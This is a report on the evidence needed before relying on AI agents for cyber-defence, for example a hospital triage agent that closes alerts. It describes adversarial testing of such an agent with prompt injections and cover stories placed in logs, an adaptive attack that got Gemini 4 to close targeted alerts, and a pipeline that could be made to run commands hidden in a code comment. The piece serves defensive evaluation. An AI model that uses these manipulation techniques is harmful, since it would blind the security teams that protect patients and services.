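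Supporters of faster automation think a defender who waits for approval will lose to an automated attacker. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, says human-speed security operations will struggle against machine-speed attacks. Forescout has a commercial interest in this view, but the fastest intrusion CrowdStrike has recorded supports it. The intruder reached a second machine in 27 seconds. Ferguson also accepts that in hospitals and factories the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack.

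The cost rule can show how much speed matters. Let *D* be the total damage an attack would do, and *h* the chance that it happens before a person can respond. The loss avoided by acting now is then roughly

$$L = hD$$

| Action | Threshold if *h* is 10% | Threshold if *h* is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop (*C* = $500, *D* = $50,000) | 9% | 1% |
| Shut down a plant (*C* = $5m, *D* = $10m) | 83% | 33% |

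Faster attackers therefore strengthen the case for automatic action, but only up to a point. However fast the attack, *h* can't exceed 100%, so the plant's owner still needs to be at least 33% sure. Speed is a good reason to preapprove low-disruption actions, but a much weaker one for letting an agent take highly disruptive actions on little evidence.

It also isn't clear how often defenders need to respond within seconds. Attacks that spread without human direction are not new. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of WannaCry, malicious software that spread by itself to between 3 million and 16 million computers. WannaCry struck in 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. Organisations that had installed the fix were protected without having to respond within seconds or rely on an AI system's judgement.

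The latest automated attacks mostly exploit basic weaknesses too. Criminals have adopted frameworks such as ARTEX, in which teams of agents probe a target for openings. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that one company found such frameworks running on 8,105 machines. In advice published on 24 November 2026, the NCSC says these tools exploit weaknesses such as default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems. It expects AI to be the best defence against them eventually, but says organisations should put basic security first.

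One measure it recommends is the tripwire, such as a fake password left where no legitimate user would find it. Tripwires let defenders act quickly without having to trust an opaque model. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to use the fake password, so *p* is close to 100% when someone does, and a fixed rule can suspend the account within a second. A tripwire won't catch an intruder who never triggers it, and the hospital will still need some way to judge ambiguous activity such as the contractor's 02:40 login.

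Chismon himself says that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on the problem. Cyber Shield's five-year timetable allows time for that research, but in a national system one faulty fix could disrupt many public services at once.

### What EU law requires

All of this advice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Its Article 15 covers many weaknesses of machine-learning defences. It requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to make them suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to state their accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, suppliers must also take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model.

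Most cyber-defence products probably fall outside Article 15, because it applies only to high-risk systems. In critical infrastructure, the Act counts AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, which explains this category, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A water company's AI for monitoring pressure could therefore have to meet Article 15, while the AI that protects its computer network from intruders would not. Hospitals aren't on that list, so a hospital's triage agent would probably fall outside this category even without the recital.

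The exclusion makes sense for software that only raises alerts, but it is harder to defend for an agent that can shut down a pumping station. The Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people's health and safety, which could describe such an agent. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a court might decide that an agent with this much control isn't solely a cybersecurity component, though suppliers can't tell from the text whether it would.

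Even suppliers of high-risk systems don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Organisations that use these products have separate duties. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers larger hospitals, requires them to take proportionate measures against cyber risks, whether or not those measures involve AI, and requires their management to approve and oversee the measures. A hospital board that buys an agent from a supplier is still responsible for deciding whether the agent may disconnect the scan server.

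## What evidence would warrant relying on such a system?

A hospital board deciding whether to let an agent close alerts will probably start with the supplier's test results. If the supplier reports that its agent missed none of the attacks in a test, the value of that result depends heavily on how many attacks there were.

### What a perfect score shows

Let *p* be the agent's true miss rate and *n* the number of attacks in the test. If the attacks are independent, meaning that missing one makes the agent no more likely to miss another, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An agent that misses 1% of attacks would get a perfect score on a test of 100 about 37% of the time, so such a score is weak evidence that its miss rate is below 1%.

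Statisticians usually look for the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value of *p* is the 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read that an operation has caused no complications so far. The rule is accurate enough for *n* above 30, but smaller tests need the exact formula.

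| Attacks tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Time for the hospital to meet that many real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 5 weeks |
| 25 | 11% | 4 months |
| 60 | 5% | 10 months |
| 300 | 1% | 4 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 41 years |

The last column assumes, as before, that the hospital gets 2,000 alerts a day and that one in 10,000 comes from an attack. Waiting for real attacks would take too long, so the hospital has to plant test attacks.

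Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks in Canale's test, so the 11% bound applies there. It also lost none when he had an adaptive attacker target seven attacks, but that result is consistent with a true loss rate of 35%. These bounds also assume that the attacks are independent. Nearly all the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH came from scans of a web server, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate attacks.

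The number of attacks the hospital needs in its test depends on the cost of a missed intruder. If a check costs $5 and a missed intruder costs $1 million, an alert is worth checking when the chance that it comes from an attack is above 1 in 200,000. If one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack and the agent misses a share *m* of attacks, about *m*/10,000 of the alerts it closes come from attacks. That is below 1 in 200,000 if *m* is below 5%, so a test of 60 attacks without a miss would be enough. If a missed intruder costs $10 million, *m* has to be below 0.5%, and the test has to include 600 attacks without a miss.

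### The limits of testing

For some software, no feasible test is long enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered programs whose failure could kill people. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose a program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and an observer had no opinion about it beforehand. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is then

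$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. It would need a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of running for another billion.

Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one military-style command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

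A good track record adds less assurance than people might expect. If a company's last ten products all met their target, an observer with no earlier opinion would give the next one an 11/12 chance, or 92%, of doing the same. Littlewood and Strigini thought combining such evidence with testing would help, but not nearly enough for the most demanding requirements.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returned to the subject. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made it more important that the test itself was sound, including its method for judging whether each answer is right. The paper also rejected other people's claim that the earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit varies with the system and with how much testing somebody can pay for.

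A hospital needs far less evidence than an airline to rely on such a system. A well-funded test could show that the system misses no more than 5% of attacks, or even 0.5%. If intruders behaved like random faults, a few hundred planted attacks might be enough to show this.

### What an adaptive attacker changes

The 3/*n* rule works only if future attacks come from the same population as the tested ones, but an adaptive attacker looks for attacks outside that population. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same requirement for ordinary software, where test cases have to be statistically representative of real use.

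Suppose an agent catches all 300 attacks in a test. Its true miss rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an intruder who tries 300 independent variants on his own copy of the agent has a 95% chance of finding at least one that it misses. He can then use it at every hospital that runs the same agent. The agent would miss nearly all of those attacks, even though the test result was correct.

A bigger test doesn't solve this. The security company Picus ran more than 338 million simulated attacks in customers' live networks in the first half of 2026, and found that security tools blocked 69% of the attacker's actions on average. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports that the tools blocked Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing program, 94% of the time when it used its most famous method, but 3% of the time when it read passwords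 from the Windows registry. An intruder who knows this will use the registry. Even the 94% applies only to one known version of Mimikatz, which an attacker could recompile.

Attackers also get better between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to take over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened simulated network, but both newer Astra models succeeded. A network that passed a test against Sol could therefore fail a few months later without having changed. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautions that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team.

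A bound on the miss rate is still useful against criminals who send the same attack to thousands of organisations without studying any of them. For attackers who do study their targets, the hospital needs testers who search for weaknesses the way an intruder would.

### An assurance case for closing low-risk alerts

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Suppose the hospital wants its agent to close low-risk alerts without review. A fixed policy defines which alerts are low-risk and excludes any that involve the scan server or an administrator's account, which leaves about 1,000 of the 2,000 daily alerts. The assurance case must then support the claim that fewer attacks will go undetected if the agent handles these alerts than if analysts do.

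Taddeo and colleagues' three requirements from 2019 are mainly about how a supplier builds and monitors a system. The hospital also needs tests that the system could fail, and should write down in advance what counts as failure. Otherwise a team that has already paid for the agent will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

The evidence could start with a silent trial, in which the agent judges live alerts but its verdicts have no effect. Analysts handle the same alerts as usual, without seeing the agent's verdicts. The hospital can't treat the analysts' verdicts as the truth, because an agent that copied all their mistakes would then get a perfect score. Testers should plant attacks, and an outside investigator should re-examine every case where the agent and the analysts disagree, plus a random sample of the alerts that both called harmless.

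If the testers plant 300 independent attacks that the policy rates as low-risk, the agent can miss up to eight and still have an upper bound on its miss rate below 5%. A ninth miss would count against deployment, as would missing more of the attacks than the analysts did. The analysts will probably do better in the trial than on an ordinary shift, because 300 attacks among 90,000 alerts over three months is one in 300, a much higher rate than they normally see.

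Some of the planted attacks should use methods that neither the supplier nor the hospital considered when tuning the system, and people who had no part in the tuning should write them. Canale's pipeline missed most attacks of that kind. If the agent catches fewer of these unfamiliar attacks than the analysts do, the hospital shouldn't let it close alerts. The planted attacks should also use many methods. If 300 attacks use only ten methods, and the agent tends to catch or miss all versions of a method, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 300. Using 60 methods five times each would be better.

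The next test needs skilled attackers who know the defence. The hospital gives them a copy of the agent, its instructions and the fixed policy, lets them see each verdict, and allows them as much time as a serious criminal group might spend. They can use cover stories, prompt injections or anything else an intruder could put in the logs. If they find a repeatable way to hide a whole attack, the agent fails, however many other attempts it resisted. Getting one alert closed is less serious if the same attack triggers another that reaches an analyst. In Canale's adaptive test, Gemini 4 twice closed the alert the attacker was targeting, but each attack had also set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

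If the testers find nothing, a better team might still succeed, but the result gives the board a rough idea of how much effort an attack would take. That estimate goes out of date quickly. In the UK institute's simulated network, the median cost of a successful run was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Once the agent is live, the hospital has to watch for drift. If testers plant ten attacks a week and the hospital suspends the agent whenever it misses two or more in a week, an agent that still misses 2% of attacks would be suspended about once a year by chance. If its miss rate rises to 20%, it has a 62% chance of being suspended each week, so the SOC would probably notice within two weeks. The hospital can check the monitoring by secretly substituting a worse model for a few weeks in the silent trial, and the agent shouldn't go live if nobody notices the change.

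The hospital also needs to rehearse stopping the agent and reversing what it has done. Switching it off takes seconds, but the SOC then has 1,000 more alerts to handle each day, which is 83 hours of daily work at five minutes per alert. If the agent has been failing for a month, 30,000 closed alerts are suspect, and rechecking them would take 2,500 hours. The SOC needs a quick way to find the closures most likely to be wrong, such as every alert the agent closed because of a maintenance note. The rehearsal fails if staff can't find these closures quickly, if the logs behind the alerts no longer exist, or if the SOC has no workable plan for the extra alerts.

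All of this evidence applies to only one version of the agent. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that running the program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. Replacing the agent's language model is a much bigger change than a repair, and one of the models that Tsegai and colleagues tried in AIDA missed most of the attack alerts.

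At AIDA's speed and prices, retesting a new version on 300 recorded attack alerts would take a little over an hour and cost about $33. The testers should keep the recordings secret and replace some of them each time, or the supplier may tune the agent to pass. If the new version exceeds the limit on misses, the hospital keeps the old one. If a supplier changes the model without telling its customers, the case for relying on the product is worthless, so the hospital should not let it close alerts.

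### The UK government's pilot

Official trials have not yet tested whether such systems can be relied on for high-stakes defence. For a 2026 trial, the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the government's science and technology department, ran a month-long search for flaws in public bodies' published code. *When AI Leaves the Lab* explains that the centre held weekly in-person sessions, gave teams access to AI models and let them build their own tools.

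One team passed each codebase through six agents in turn, each of which challenged the one before. One agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism existed. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had models follow up the results and work out how an attacker might combine several flaws. A third team turned a review of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions.

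One of the 407 findings was a flaw in code supporting a major government service. An outsider could have hidden commands in a comment on a proposed change to the code, and the automated system that processes such changes would have run those commands. The organisers found no evidence that anyone had exploited this or any other flaw.

One conclusion from the pilot was that how a team organised the work mattered more than which of the leading models it used. Another finding was that agents produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them. Both lessons would be useful to a security operations centre, but the pilot wasn't a controlled comparison of models, because the teams chose their own methods and code.

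But the pilot adds little to the hospital's assurance case, because the teams weren't triaging alerts and the published account gives no false-positive rate, miss rate or comparison with a team working without AI. A second phase will cover more departments and unpublished code. If the organisers planted known flaws in that code, they could also measure how many the models miss.

### Independent product tests

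Independent tests are one of the few ways buyers can check a supplier's claims. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* argues for them partly because security products can be a black box. The best-known tests come from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Its testers copy the methods of a real group of attackers step by step and record what each product detects.

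MITRE's 2025 evaluation round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking staff, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. MITRE (2025) says this round put more emphasis than earlier ones on blocking attacks and on alerts that analysts can act on. MITRE publishes every participant's results but doesn't rank them.

The attackers in these tests are far from adaptive. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* calls the evaluation an open-book test, because MITRE names the attack group months ahead and suppliers configure their products for that group. Suppliers can also change the settings during the test, although MITRE marks any detection that depended on a change. The results therefore show whether a supplier can make its product detect a known attack, which is much easier than catching an intruder who has studied the product.

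The number of suppliers taking part in MITRE's evaluations has also fallen, from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to use the resources elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, conceded that his team may have made the test too hard that year, according to Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*. It is difficult to make a voluntary test harder, because suppliers who expect to do badly can leave.

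AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing company, deals with this partly by not naming products that fail, so a buyer who can't find a product on the list doesn't know whether it failed or never took part. In its *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), 11 of 14 products earned certification after facing 50 attack scenarios. Even a product that stopped all 50 could have a true miss rate of about 6%. AV-Comparatives (2026) also certified nine products in a separate detection test. That test used a single attack with 14 stages, but it included harmless administrative work, so it can reveal a product that raises alarms about everything.

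A newer programme from SE Labs, a British testing company, may be more informative. It has had ethical hackers imitate known hacking groups in attacks on products from Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. Poireault reports that they follow each attack to the end, so the results should distinguish products that stopped an intruder from those that only detected one. Analysts from two research firms will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes it in January 2027.

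Even good results on these tests wouldn't be enough evidence for the hospital to rely on an agent. The tests evaluate products in a laboratory, while the hospital wants to know how often an agent wrongly closes alerts on its own network. They also don't include a comparison with the hospital's analysts or a retest after each update.

### Claims of 100%

Suppliers often present MITRE's results as perfect scores. Palo Alto Networks claimed to have detected 100% of the techniques in two successive rounds, and announced in the same statement that it was withdrawing from the next. Field Effect (2026) claims useful detections for 100% of the attack steps in the 2024 round. Its press release ends with a warning that results from a controlled test may not reflect how products perform in use.

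The steps of an attack aren't independent, so a perfect score on all of them is weaker evidence than it seems. If each imitated group counted as a single attack, a perfect score against two groups would be compatible with a miss rate of 78%. The number of steps is clearly the wrong sample size, though counting each group as one attack is too strict because an intruder's steps differ from each other.

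The percentages also may not show how a supplier reached them. IT-Administrator notes that in 2021 one step could produce several detections, so dividing detections by steps could give more than 100%. And a product can detect every step by raising an alarm about nearly everything. William Booth, who managed MITRE's evaluations, said after the 2024 round that some suppliers had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. Allie Mellen, a Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek, thinks a supplier claiming 100% has probably shown only the favourable results, used unrealistic settings or treated the test as a competition.

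### Should analysts and ordinary software meet the same standard?

SOCs rarely hold their existing defences to the standard described here, and few know how many attacks their analysts miss. When somebody tests a whole SOC, the result can be poor. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that testers from the US cybersecurity agency gained control of the central login systems at two organisations. Only one SOC detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a hospital would probably reject an agent with the same record.

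Conventional tools don't get this kind of scrutiny either. In the Picus data, defences blocked only 37% of an intruder's actions inside the network, according to Help Net Security, yet organisations keep using them because they are better than nothing. Even safety-critical software doesn't always come with a measured failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Many standards also list good practices for developers, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was little hard evidence of how much these practices help.

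A hospital has reasons to ask for more evidence about an agent than about a human analyst. A short test can support a strong claim only if people already have good grounds for believing it, and the hospital knows much more about how analysts behave than about how a new model will. Hospitals that run the same agent are also all vulnerable to the attacks it misses.

A system doesn't have to be perfect to be worth relying on. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients because human surgeons make many mistakes too. If the hospital's analysts miss 20% of the attacks among low-risk alerts, or don't read those alerts at all, an agent that misses 4% would be an improvement. Rejecting it for failing to meet a standard that the analysts were never tested against could leave the hospital less safe.

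The hospital should therefore give both the same planted attacks, as the silent trial already does. At five minutes each, 300 attacks take 25 hours of analysts' time, or two and a half hours each for a team of ten, though writing the attacks would take far longer.

Some hospitals won't be able to afford a test that large. Littlewood and Strigini argue that when the evidence can't support a strict requirement, accepting a weaker one is a social and political decision about risk, and nobody should overstate the technical evidence to avoid that decision. A board that can pay for only 60 planted attacks may still approve the agent if it catches them all, but the board should record that it is accepting a possible miss rate of 5%, or higher if an intruder has studied the agent.
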